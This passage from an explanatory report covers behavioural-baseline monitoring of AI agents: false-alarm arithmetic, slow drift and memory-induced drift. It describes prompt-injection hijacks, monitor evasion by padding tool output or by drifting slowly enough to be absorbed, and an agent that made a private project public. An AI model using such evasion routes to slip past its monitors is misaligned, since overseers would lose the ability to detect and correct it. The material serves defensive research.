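Some companies can get a baseline from their identity provider. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection builds one for each agent that uses its agent identity platform. It has six detections, but only two clearly depend on the agent's past behaviour: access to resources that the agent doesn't usually use, and a higher number of sign-ins than usual. The others are:

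- a failed attempt to reach a resource that the agent has no permission to use
- a sign-in on behalf of a user whose account is already under suspicion
- activity that matches an attack pattern known to Microsoft
- an administrator's confirmation that someone has compromised the agent

The detections contribute to the agent's risk level, which Microsoft's Conditional Access can use to block the agent. All six are offline, so they analyse activity after the sign-in and can't stop the first suspicious request. Microsoft's description doesn't include the length of the learning period or how large a change must be to trigger a detection.

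These detections cover sign-ins and access to resources, not every call inside another system. If the invoice agent used its usual token to read 400 supplier records instead of 40, it would still sign in at the normal rate and use the normal accounts system, so neither baseline detection would be likely to flag it. To catch this, the company would need its own detector that uses the accounts system's log.

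Sharif's AEBA draft covers more kinds of behaviour and would let different companies' products exchange the data. It gives each event a score from 0 to 1 that combines the rate of events, the type of action, the choice of tool and a comparison with peers. A score of 1 represents the largest deviation in the baseline period, so the scale can't distinguish that deviation from a much larger one during an attack. The draft lets developers choose the weight of each component.

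Sharif illustrates the method with an online shopping agent that usually makes payments of about $40 through one payment service and generates about eight events a minute. An injected prompt makes it try to send $5,000 to a new recipient through a different service, 15 times in 30 seconds. Almost any detector would flag such a large change. The draft includes no test on real or simulated agents.

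Sharif's document is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, and this one doesn't belong to any of the streams through which drafts become RFCs. A company can borrow its list of fields and features, but shouldn't expect products to support the format.

### Learned baselines and declared lists

A company can also write down what an agent may do instead of learning it from past behaviour. A declared list might let the invoice agent read purchase orders at any time but update a supplier only when there is an open ticket. The list works from the agent's first day, produces the same result every time, and lets staff see why an action was blocked. It also has no learning period during which an attack could be recorded as normal behaviour.

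A list that fits the work is hard to write. Sequeira and colleagues give the example of an email address that is a legitimate recipient in one task and an attacker's target in another. Including the address lets the attack through, while leaving it out blocks the legitimate email. A learned detector can also use information about where the agent got the address and what it did beforehand.

Sequeira and colleagues compared Agent-Sentry with Progent, which enforces written rules about tools and values, and with CaMeL, which fixes a plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text. The results for Agent-Sentry come from runs that it had not seen in training:

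| System | False alarms, new tasks | Attacks blocked, new tasks | False alarms, public benchmarks | Attacks blocked, public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry with XGBoost | 3.6% | 96.8% | 30.9% | 91.2% |
| Agent-Sentry with rules | 10.7% | 95.3% | 12.9% | 93.2% |
| Progent | 30.8% | 97.7% | 6.3% | 88.4% |
| CaMeL | Not tested | Not tested | 69.0% | 99.3% |

Neither approach is clearly better. Progent wrongly stopped far more normal runs on the new tasks but the fewest on the public benchmarks. Those benchmarks supplied only 126 normal runs, so Sequeira and colleagues added a tenth of their own data when they trained the XGBoost version. They also wrote some of Progent's rules themselves, and better rules might have changed its results. They advertise a higher figure for Agent-Sentry on the public benchmarks, 94.3% of attacks blocked with 4.9% false alarms, but they tested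 that version on the same runs it was trained on.

The two approaches can also be combined. TraceAegis learns rules in plain language, so staff could review them and adopt the good ones as a declared list. The company would then have to update the list when the agent's work changed, but a week of unusual activity in the log couldn't change it automatically.

A declared list is better for the invoice agent's rare and dangerous actions. The company already knows that every supplier update needs a ticket, and two past examples are too few for a useful baseline. A learned baseline is better for common actions that are suspicious only in unusual amounts or combinations. Few people could say in advance how many supplier records the agent should read on a busy Monday, but a few months of logs would give a reasonable estimate.

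## Why behavioural baselines give false alarms

Attacks on agents are probably rare compared with ordinary work, so even a detector that flags only a small share of normal sessions can be wrong almost every time it raises an alert.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and an attacker hijacks one of them. The detector catches 95% of hijacked sessions and has a false alarm rate of 1%. On an average day it raises 0.95 true alerts and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,999), so fewer than 1 alert in 100 is true.

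In general, the share of alerts that are right, or precision, is

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of sessions that attackers hijack, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Half the alerts are right when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which requires

f = pd / (1 − p) = 0.95 / 9,999 ≈ 0.0095%.

For half of its alerts to be real hijacks, the detector could wrongly flag only about one normal session in 10,500. Catching more hijacks hardly helps, since even perfect detection would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 8.7%.

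People often overlook this effect, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considered a small computer network with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught 70% of the intrusive records and wrongly flagged one normal record in 100,000, 58% of its alerts would be right. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be right, even if it caught every intrusive record. Axelsson reviewed only two published anomaly detectors, and both had false alarm rates of at least one in 10,000. Those detectors are now very old, but the arithmetic applies to any detector.

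Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate false alarms as long as they made up no more than about half of all alerts. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that operators would stop trusting an alarm well before that point. In the example of 10,000 sessions, checking each alert for five minutes would take more than eight hours a day. A company might accept that to find a hijack almost every day. But if attackers succeeded only once a month, it would have to check about 3,000 false alarms for each real attack.

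### Why normal behaviour keeps changing

A false alarm rate of 0.0095% leaves very little room for legitimate variation, and agents vary more than conventional programs. Given the same invoice twice, the invoice agent might search for the purchase order by number the first time and by supplier name the second. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) hypothesises that the order in which an agent calls its tools is much steadier than the values it passes to them. If so, a baseline of tool order should give fewer false alarms than one of search terms. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests running the same scenario repeatedly to find the agent's normal range of behaviour before treating anything outside it as drift.

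Some of the variation comes from the agent's own mistakes. *AgentGuardian* (2026), which describes a system that learns access rules for agents, counts false alarms separately from runs that fail because the model invented a tool call. Such a run is not an attack, but an alert about it may still give the company useful information.

New tools and tasks cause a more predictable burst of alerts. If the company gives the invoice agent a currency converter and 8% of its 320 daily invoices are in foreign currency, a detector that flags unseen tools will raise about 26 alerts a day until somebody updates the baseline. A detector can also fail because it was trained on the wrong kind of data. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security system for agents that includes a classifier trained on the text of prompt injections. When the researchers applied this classifier to every type of action, the system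 blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of these blocks by misclassifying ordinary actions, such as writing files and sending emails, as injections.

With the default settings, which send the troublesome types of action to a different check, the system blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions. That is a good result, but it is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 6%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.0095%, the researchers would have needed about 31,500 legitimate actions without a false alarm.

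A model update can make an agent's most common sequence of steps unfamiliar to the baseline. For example, a new model might read the supplier's record before matching each invoice, which the old model never did. In the earlier scoring example, that step has a surprise of 10.0 bits, so a threshold of 9 bits would flag every invoice. A new line in the agent's standing instructions could have the same effect, but the company would know about that change. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), developers who used GPT-4 in March 2023 reported changes in its behaviour although nobody had announced an update, and their reports took about a week to reveal the problem. A company in that position could easily mistake a burst of false alarms for an attack.

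Changes in other people's text can also make a detector less reliable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer service agents that failed at their tasks without reporting an error. They measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they changed the model that played the customer, the AUROC of a detector based on the conversation's text fell from 0.805 to 0.547. A detector based on the agent's internal states changed only from 0.781 to 0.810. A text-based baseline for the invoice agent might similarly become unreliable when a large supplier starts using a new email template.

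A short learning period makes all these problems worse. When Sequeira and colleagues trained and tested Agent-Sentry on public benchmarks, they had only 11 normal runs for the shopping agent. The version with decision trees wrongly stopped 64% of those runs, and the version with simple rules stopped 27%. Even a few hundred runs are too few to set a threshold that keeps false alarms very rare. To find the score that only one normal session in 10,500 exceeds, a company needs at least 10,500 normal sessions, and preferably several times as many. If each invoice counts as a session, the invoice agent would take 33 working days to produce that minimum.

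### The invoice agent at year end

Suppose the company builds the agent's baseline between September and November and again gets an average of 40 supplier records an hour and a threshold of 55, three standard deviations above the average.

In the last five working days of December, suppliers send twice as many invoices as usual. The agent reads about 80 records an hour, eight standard deviations above the mean, so the detector flags all 40 working hours. The accounts staff also run the agent on Saturday to list deliveries for which no invoice has arrived, a new task that involves reading hundreds of purchase orders. The volume, timing and sequence of the agent's calls are all unusual because the company is closing its books.

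Staff could raise the threshold to 90 records an hour. If they forgot to lower it in January, an attacker could read about 50 extra records in an ordinary hour without triggering an alert, compared with about 15 under the old threshold. Data from the previous December would help, but they cover only one year end, and the agent may have used a different model then.

Ignoring the alerts for a week is also risky. Axelsson mentions old advice that a burglar should strike during normal working hours, because staff who are used to false alarms are less likely to react. A criminal who sends a forged change of bank details in the last week of December has the same advantage.

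### How a balanced test set flatters a detector

Researchers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of attacks and normal runs. This gives them enough attacks to measure the detection rate, but it makes precision look much better than it would be in practice. The following table shows the results for the same detector, with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, on 10,000 sessions:

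| Hijacked sessions | True alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| 200 (2%) | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| 1 (0.01%) | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |

In the test of TraceAegis on the clinic agent, the DeepSeek-V3 version detected 96.3% of abnormal runs with an implied false alarm rate of 3%. Its precision was 97% because half of the runs were abnormal. At the same rates, its precision would be about 0.3% if only one session in 10,000 were abnormal.

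Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents. In test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations tested what happened when that share changed.

### A test with rare attacks, new tools and new data

Abbasi and colleagues then ran such tests themselves, on two datasets. AgentDrift contains 12,536 artificial runs covering email, banking, web, coding and medicine. It includes 5,536 successful attacks, 1,500 failed attacks, 4,000 ordinary runs and 1,500 "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are hard to tell from attacks. The second dataset comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle tasks such as banking and travel booking. It has 2,294 runs in which an attack succeeded and 392 without an attack.

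They tested several kinds of detector:

- a simple statistical model, logistic regression, that uses ten behavioural features, such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' output
- the same type of model with counts of each tool added
- a small neural network that reads the order of the calls along with the ten features
- a network that reads a numerical summary of each step's text
- a model that counts words and phrases in the full text of each run
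- AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, in which a language model judges whether each action serves the user's request

The first five learned from labelled attacks as well as normal runs, so they are not pure behavioural baselines. For these, the researchers chose the threshold that caught 80% of the attacks in the training data and did not adjust it on the test data. AlignmentCheck had no training on either dataset and used its own decision rule. The table gives the results on AgentDrift, with precision calculated for a case where attackers hijack 2% of sessions:

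| Detector | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural features | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Features and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Order of calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Words and phrases | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | At least 77% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

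The second detector raises more than 12 false alarms for each true alert, despite an AUROC of 0.879. If attackers hijacked 0.1% of sessions, its precision would be 0.4%. Precision also depends on the kind of normal work being monitored. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs but 38.7% of hard negatives, so at a 2% attack rate its precision would be 11.7% with ordinary runs and 3.9% with hard negatives. An accounts department whose legitimate work often resembles fraud should therefore expect more false alarms than an average figure suggests.

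The researchers next hid the names of tools at test time without changing anything else. With every name hidden, the AUROC of the detector that reads the order of calls fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The false alarm rate of the detector with tool counts rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. The simplest detector doesn't use tool names, so its AUROC stayed at 0.830 and it became the best of the three. The ranking of the detectors started to change when about half of the tool calls used unfamiliar names.

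The neural network had an input for unknown tools, but no training run had used it, so the network hadn't learned to handle unfamiliar tools and tended to treat them as signs of an attack. When the researchers randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training, the false alarm rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names they hid. This is an easy precaution for any company that expects to add tools.

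In the third test, the researchers trained the detectors on AgentDrift and used them on AgentDojo. All five trained detectors had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, so they were no better than guessing. The same types of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself. The gap is partly because the detectors had learned how each dataset was made. In AgentDrift, for example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training runs but only 5% of successful attacks. In AgentDojo, a simple search for five fixed phrases used by the attackers gives an AUROC of 0.998, but a real attacker would have no reason to use any of them.

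AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo, where its AUROC was 0.93 with either model. But with Llama it flagged 17.3% of normal runs, which gives a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude it flagged only 3.8%, which gives a precision of 32% at the same attack rate. That estimate is uncertain because there were few normal runs (the 95% interval is 20% to 59%). The Claude version had a much higher false alarm rate on AgentDrift, which suggests that a company would have to test the monitor on its own agents before relying on it.

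An attacker could also exploit a weakness in the detectors by lengthening the tool output that carried the attack. Adding 1,200 characters cut the detection rate from 77.1% to 3.3% for the model with tool counts, and to zero for the neural network that read the order of calls. The researchers tested only how the extra text affected the scores, not whether the attacks would still have worked.

These results come from one artificial dataset and one set of recorded benchmark runs, and the researchers built most of the detectors themselves, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial products. However, the rarer attacks are, the larger the share of alarms that are false, and this arithmetic applies to every product.

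### An open world and a narrow job

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why anomaly detection had succeeded in research but rarely in working networks. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples. An anomaly detector has examples of normal activity and must treat everything else as suspicious, which works only if the examples cover nearly all normal activity. They called this condition a closed world and argued that network traffic does not meet it.

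Sommer and Paxson identified five difficulties in using machine learning to detect network attacks. Errors do far more damage than a bad book recommendation does to an online shop. Real attack data are scarce. Normal network traffic varies enormously. Alerts flag unusual activity, but operators need to know whether it is harmful. Finally, researchers have few realistic datasets on which to test their systems. Sommer and Paxson recommended giving a detector a narrow task and defining the threat clearly, rather than abandoning machine learning for security.

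An agent like the invoice agent meets that recommendation better than a whole network does. It has five tools and does one kind of work, and each entry in its log has a clear meaning. An investigator can learn far more from "Read fifty supplier records for one invoice" than from an unusual pattern of network packets. Sequeira and colleagues also base Agent-Sentry on the idea that companies deploy agents for specific purposes, so a detector can learn the limited range of things they do.

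Even with a narrow job, an agent's conditions aren't fully predictable. Anyone can email the invoice agent, suppliers change their documents, and the model may change without notice. Attack data are still scarce, so researchers rely on artificial runs. In the main test of Agent-Sentry, the lowest false alarm rate for any agent was 0.6%. That is much better than most detectors in the October study, but if attackers hijacked one session in 10,000, the rate would have to be more than 60 times lower for half the alerts to be right. Sommer and Paxson's objection is therefore weaker for an agent with a narrow job, but a company still shouldn't let a baseline make decisions by itself.

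### What the remedies cost

Raising an alert only when two signals agree can reduce false alarms. Suppose each signal catches 95% of hijacks and has a false alarm rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.01% of normal sessions, and nearly half of the alerts will be right. However, the two together will catch about 90% of hijacks instead of 95%.

Real signals are rarely independent, as the invoice agent's year end shows. If the second signal also fired on a fifth of the first one's false alarms, the combined false alarm rate would be 0.2%, and only about 4% of alerts would be correct. Signals from different sources should share fewer false alarms. For example, the company could combine the volume of record reads with a check that an invoice's account number matches the one on file. Naagarajan and Streif combined three signals (an agent's internal state, tool errors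 and text) and obtained an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.787 for the best single signal. The improvement is modest and concerns failed tasks rather than attacks.

Separate baselines for each task would also help at year end, since 80 record reads an hour could be normal in December and suspicious in March. But each baseline would have less data, and an attacker could hide extra reads in a task with a looser baseline, such as the search for duplicate suppliers.

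After an approved change to the model, tools or instructions, the company can start a new learning period. The detector will miss more attacks until it has learned the new behaviour. If each learning period takes two weeks and the company makes a change every month, the agent will lack a reliable baseline almost half the time.

A quicker option is to keep the detector and adjust its threshold. When Abbasi and colleagues moved their detectors to an unfamiliar area of work, they used 200 unlabelled runs to reset the thresholds and return the number of alerts to its earlier level. The false alarm rate of the detector with tool counts fell from between 50% and 72% to between 22% and 31%, but the neural network that reads the order of calls then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. The adjustment reduced the number of alerts without making the detector better at choosing which sessions to flag.

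If the company tests a new model on old invoices before approving it, those runs can also provide a first baseline. *RADE* (2026) recommends running the old and new versions on the same fixed set of requests and measuring how often the outcome differs. If 30 of 500 invoices had different outcomes, staff could review those 30. The measure misses changes that leave the type of outcome the same, such as matching an invoice to a different purchase order, so the company would have to check the matches too.

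Graded alerts avoid treating every unusual session as an emergency. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes reviewing an agent if its score is up to 1.5 times the threshold and taking it offline if the score is higher. In a simulation, this rule made no errors in separating normal agents from those with artificially introduced drift, but real agents are unlikely to be so easy to separate. The invoice agent's threshold is three standard deviations, so the rule would take it offline above 4.5. Its year-end workload scores 8, so it would go offline in its busiest week unless staff had planned an exception.

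The delay before a review also gives an attacker time. If the invoice agent reads 60 records an hour instead of 40, its score is 4, and the company waits for a person to review it. A two-hour wait would let the attacker take about 40 extra records. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for ordinary intrusion detection, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. As a compromise, it proposes that the company wait for a set time before responding.

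The length of the wait should depend on what the agent is trying to do. Extra reads can usually wait for a daily review, where staff can start with the highest scores, as Naagarajan and Streif recommend for failed runs. Changes to bank details should wait for a person's approval in any case, and forgeries are probably more common among these requests than hijacks are among all sessions. If one request in 50 were forged, about two in three alerts from the detector in the first example would be correct.

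## Why behavioural baselines miss slow drift

The invoice agent's work changes for legitimate reasons, so a company that never updates the baseline will get more and more false alarms. If the detector keeps learning from recent activity, those alarms stop, but a harmful change that arrives slowly enough also becomes part of the baseline. Adjusting the learning rate reduces one problem but worsens the other, because a growing business and an agent that slowly reads more than it should can produce the same log.

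In *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), one detector compared an agent's tool use with a rolling history while that use gradually changed. The anomaly score rose to 0.388 at step 261, then fell to 0.270 by step 299 because the new behaviour had filled the history and become part of the baseline. The paper recommends comparing the agent's behaviour with a reference fixed when the company first admits the agent.

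### Where drift comes from

Sometimes only the agent's work changes. If the company gains a few suppliers every month, the agent reads more supplier records. This growth is harmless, but it can hide a harmful increase.

The agent's memory or model can also change. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) distinguishes this from drift in older machine learning systems, because an agent's behaviour can shift through its ongoing interactions. *DriftGuard* (2026), which covers drift caused by memory, separates changes in an agent's actions from changes in their outcomes. An agent's actions can change when it chooses a different tool, passes different values to a tool or makes its calls in a different order. For example, the invoice agent might match the same invoices with the same tool but accept larger price differences.

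An agent can accumulate permissions while its behaviour stays the same. The log records what the agent did, so it doesn't show permissions the agent has never used.

Someone may deliberately change an agent's behaviour gradually so that the detector learns to accept it. Staff usually can't distinguish this from innocent drift by looking at the log. The company therefore needs limits on how far the agent's behaviour can change, whatever the cause.

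### How a moving baseline absorbs a rise

Suppose a small branch runs its own copy of the invoice agent, which reads 100 supplier records a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Each evening, the detector moves its baseline b part of the way towards that day's total x:

new b = b + a(x − b).

The learning rate a is 0.1, so the baseline moves a tenth of the way toward each day's total. The detector raises an alarm if a day's total is at least 30 above the baseline.

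Now suppose the total rises by d records every day. Let g be the gap between a day's total and the baseline that morning. The evening update closes a × g of the gap, and the next day's rise adds d, so

next g = (1 − a)g + d.

The gap stops changing when both sides are equal, which gives

g = d/a.

If d is 0.5, the gap settles at 0.5/0.1 = 5 records a day. After 100 days the agent reads 150 records a day, 50% more than at the start, but the baseline has risen to about 145. The gap depends on the speed of the rise and the learning rate, not on how far the agent has already moved. A University of Texas teaching page shows the same lag in a simulated trend and states that smaller learning rates increase it.

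Ordinary noise doesn't make the drift much easier to detect. If the daily totals vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the detector will average about 0.7 alerts over the 100 days, compared with about 0.2 without drift. Staff who saw a single alert in three months would probably put it down to chance.

A smaller learning rate makes slow drift easier to detect, but an approved change then causes more alarms. The table ignores noise:

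| Learning rate | Final gap during the slow rise | First alarm during the slow rise | Days of alarms after an approved jump from 100 to 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | Never | 5 |
| 0.05 | 10 | Never | 10 |
| 0.01 | 50 | Day 92 | 51 |
| 0 (fixed baseline) | No limit | Day 60 | Every day until staff reset it |

With a rate of 0.1, the alarms after a sudden jump stop on the sixth day whether or not anyone has investigated.

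### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum detects drift by adding up deviations that are individually too small to matter. *Many Steps into One* (2026) traces the method to work by Page in 1954. For the branch's agent, the detector could calculate each day

S = max(0, S + x − 100 − 5)

and raise an alarm when S exceeds 50. The 100 is the original mean, which doesn't move. The 5 is an allowance for ordinary variation. S can't fall below zero, so a quiet month doesn't offset a later rise.

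For the first ten days of the slow rise, the daily total is no more than 105 and S stays at zero. Day 11 adds 0.5 to S, and each later day adds 0.5 more than the day before. S reaches 45.5 on day 23 and 52.5 on day 24, when the agent is reading 112 records a day. Noise would move this date by several days. If the workload doesn't change, noise will cause a false alarm about once in 930 days.

A moving average can also detect the rise if the detector compares that average with the original mean. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* explains that such charts respond faster to a shift than charts of single values, because they use all the earlier data. In this example, the average from the previous section would cross the usual limit of three standard errors on day 22. The moving baseline fails because the detector instead compares each day's total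 with an average that has already risen with the earlier totals.

Both methods have the drawback of raising an alarm after every approved change in workload. If the branch takes on more suppliers and the agent's total rises to 120, the cumulative sum grows by 15 a day and passes 50 on the fourth day. It will keep raising alarms until staff enter a new mean. The moving baseline would adjust to the same increase without raising an alarm, apart from any caused by noise.

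A small permanent rise is harder to detect. If the total settles at 104, it stays within the allowance, and without noise S would remain at zero. *Many Steps into One* disputes an earlier claim that detection takes infinitely long in such cases. With the noise in this example, detection would take about 60 days on average.

Cumulative sums are well suited to detecting gradual change. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, includes a test of a simulated machine that slowly wears out over 200 steps. Detectors that look for individual outliers find nothing at first, but the growing deviation suits a cumulative sum. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies the method to language model agents by adding up how surprising their behaviour is.

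Results on real models can be much worse than the arithmetic suggests. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes detection rules that researchers developed on one model and applied unchanged to two others. The cumulative sum detected only six of 18 drifting conversations with one model and one of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16, but also flagged six and three of the 12 conversations without drift. A monitor in the same study couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change came at turn 34.

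*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports the opposite failure. In its experiments with reinforcement learning agents, a cumulative sum had a false alarm rate above 95% with no drift, because the normal errors in the signal changed over time. The invoice agent's totals have the same problem at year end.

### When memory changes the agent's choices

An agent's memory can change its decisions without changing how much it does. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) created 105 scenarios in which an agent does a professional task while its memory contains irrelevant facts about the user's private life. These facts express one of five tendencies, such as impatience or extreme thrift. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent must choose a "quick" or "comprehensive" check before merging a large product catalogue.

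The researchers tested eight models, running each scenario five times with no memories, with neutral memories and with biased ones. They measured the share of important settings that changed from their no-memory value to a worse one. Depending on the model, this share was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with biased ones.

Similar wording explained part of the effect. When the researchers swapped biased memories between scenarios to remove shared words, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4. The effect also persisted when three widely used memory systems stored and retrieved the facts. These systems often removed the personal context, so a habit from private life could reach the model as a general instruction.

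Many real tools have settings that could drift in this way. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 public tools and flagged 608 (10%). They then induced drift in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tested, and in three of 50 others. In one case, an agent made a private code project public.

These figures describe a worst case. A language model revised the scenarios to make the drift as large as possible, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Because each test involved a single tool call with all the memories present from the start, the study didn't measure how behaviour changes as notes accumulate. However, a small share of biased memories caused almost the full effect, so an agent's choices might change abruptly after a few notes.

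For example, the invoice agent might save a note that the finance manager hates delays, then start choosing a looser tolerance when it matches invoices. The number and order of its calls would stay the same, so a baseline built on them would not reveal the change. The detector would have to record the tolerance to catch it.

Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced how often it chose worse settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A filter removed every biased memory from the benchmark, but on 50 harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. A company can avoid the problem for its most important settings by fixing them in the tool, where the model can't change them.

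### When feedback changes the reference

Some detectors also learn from how people respond to their alerts. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes one for coding agents. The detector keeps two lists of short example sentences, one of good working habits and one of mistakes that users have flagged. When a user sends the agent a message, the detector averages the message's similarity to the three closest examples on each list and subtracts one average from the other. It can raise an alert if the message is closer to the mistakes.

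Nautilus Compass scores users' messages and not the agent's actions, so it would be of little use for an invoice agent that runs unattended. But other detectors could use the same feedback method. When users mark an alert as true or false, the system multiplies the weight of each example that caused it by

0.7^(false alarms) × 1.1^(true alarms),

and keeps the result between 0.05 and 2. One false alarm therefore reduces the weight by 30%, and it takes four true ones to restore it. The message behind a false alarm also joins the list of good examples.

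Such feedback could make drift part of the baseline. If a user dismisses an alert about a slightly unusual request, that request becomes an example of good work, and the next one can be a little more unusual without triggering an alert. Since most alerts are likely to be false, users may start dismissing them out of habit.

Wang includes a safeguard against this. Before a change takes effect, the system tests the old and new lists on the same 100 messages. It accepts the change only if the AUROC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if the AUROC falls by more than 0.01, and marks anything in between as marginal. The feedback doesn't change the test messages, so they serve as a fixed reference, but the test can only detect problems that those messages cover.

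The test messages are also less independent than they should be, because Wang had already used errors on them to improve the list of mistakes. That change raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.923. The paper's abstract gives an AUROC of 0.83 on separate messages from real sessions, but Wang writes in the section on that test that the results will follow later. The detector's design creates a risk that months of mistaken feedback would gradually change what it accepts, but neither Wang nor anyone else has measured that risk.

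### Amazon's advice to keep updating

In *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises companies to collect two to four weeks of data for a baseline, then update it weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". It also recommends Amazon CloudWatch, a detector with a moving baseline, to catch gradual changes that fixed thresholds miss.

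A baseline that adapts quickly may miss gradual changes, although the warning about frozen baselines is reasonable. AWS lets customers choose how fast its detector adapts, and acknowledges in *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* that a faster setting is more likely to treat "a real, lasting change as normal". Customers can also exclude periods such as deployments from the training data, but slow drift has no obvious dates to exclude.

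According to AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, the detector trains on up to two weeks of data and accounts for trends. In the branch example, a plain average of the last two weeks would lag about four records behind the agent. A model that had learned the upward trend might predict the whole rise and leave no gap. AWS says elsewhere that the expected range can take up to several hours to adapt after a sudden change, so an unexplained new level could look normal by the next day.

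How far a slow rise can move from the baseline depends heavily on how often the company updates it. Suppose the branch recalculates its average once a month from the previous 30 days. By the end of the second month of the slow rise, the gap between the current count and the average reaches about 22 records, and ordinary noise will have caused two or three alerts that month. With weekly updates, based on the previous seven days, the gap never exceeds 5. AWS's advice to update the baselines of stable agents less often is therefore sound, as long as staff investigate the alerts before the next update includes the higher counts in the average.

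An outdated reference may weaken detection less than AWS implies. Naagarajan and Streif made their agent's choices more random by changing a setting, then scored 150 new runs against the old reference. The AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and recalibration raised it to 0.814. This was one change to one agent, and larger changes could weaken detection more. However, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* cites a 2025 study by Shukla in which behavioural monitors detected four kinds of anomaly, including goal drift, faster than static thresholds.

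AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* also suggests scoring the quality of an agent's work, such as its accuracy and choice of tools. These scores help catch slow drift if the company sets a fixed minimum. A detector that only flags sudden drops could miss a gradual decline in the same way.

### A fixed reference beside the moving one

The company can run a moving baseline and a fixed reference together. Their alarms help staff decide what to investigate:

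| Moving baseline | Fixed reference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | Sudden change |
| No alarm | Alarm | Slow drift, or an old change that nobody has approved |
| Alarm | No alarm | Sudden return to the original level, perhaps after a busy season |
| No alarm | No alarm | No large change in what the detector measures |

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for agents that must pass a conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law's requirements. The company keeps dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and policies, and compares the agent's behaviour with that of the version it assessed. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the company assesses the agent again.

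The company should require a reason for each reset of the fixed reference and record who approved it. If staff reset the reference whenever it triggers an alarm, it becomes another moving baseline.

Comparing long periods also helps, because averages vary less than daily figures. At the branch, the average for the first month of the slow rise is only about eight records above the previous month's, but that is three times the standard error of the difference, so it's unlikely to be chance. Sharif's 90-day baseline would also help. After 90 days of the rise, it would lag about 23 records behind the agent, and noise would then trigger an alarm on roughly one day in four.

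A ratio can separate drift from growth. If the number of invoices doubles at year end, the agent should read twice as many supplier records, but about the same number per invoice. A fixed reference for this ratio would therefore need fewer resets than one for the daily total.

To check for memory drift, the company can run the agent on the same set of past invoices with its current notes and with the notes it had when the company approved it. Each version needs several runs because the agent's choices also vary by chance. If the model, tools and instructions are the same, a consistent difference in the results probably comes from the notes. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* similarly proposes testing a copy of an agent in a sandbox when signs of drift appear.

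Some limits should never come from past behaviour. The company might cap the branch's agent at 150 supplier records a day and require an open ticket for every change of bank details. The cap would not reveal the slow rise until day 100, but it would stop the rise there. The ticket rule would apply no matter how common such changes had become.

### Reviewing accumulated permissions

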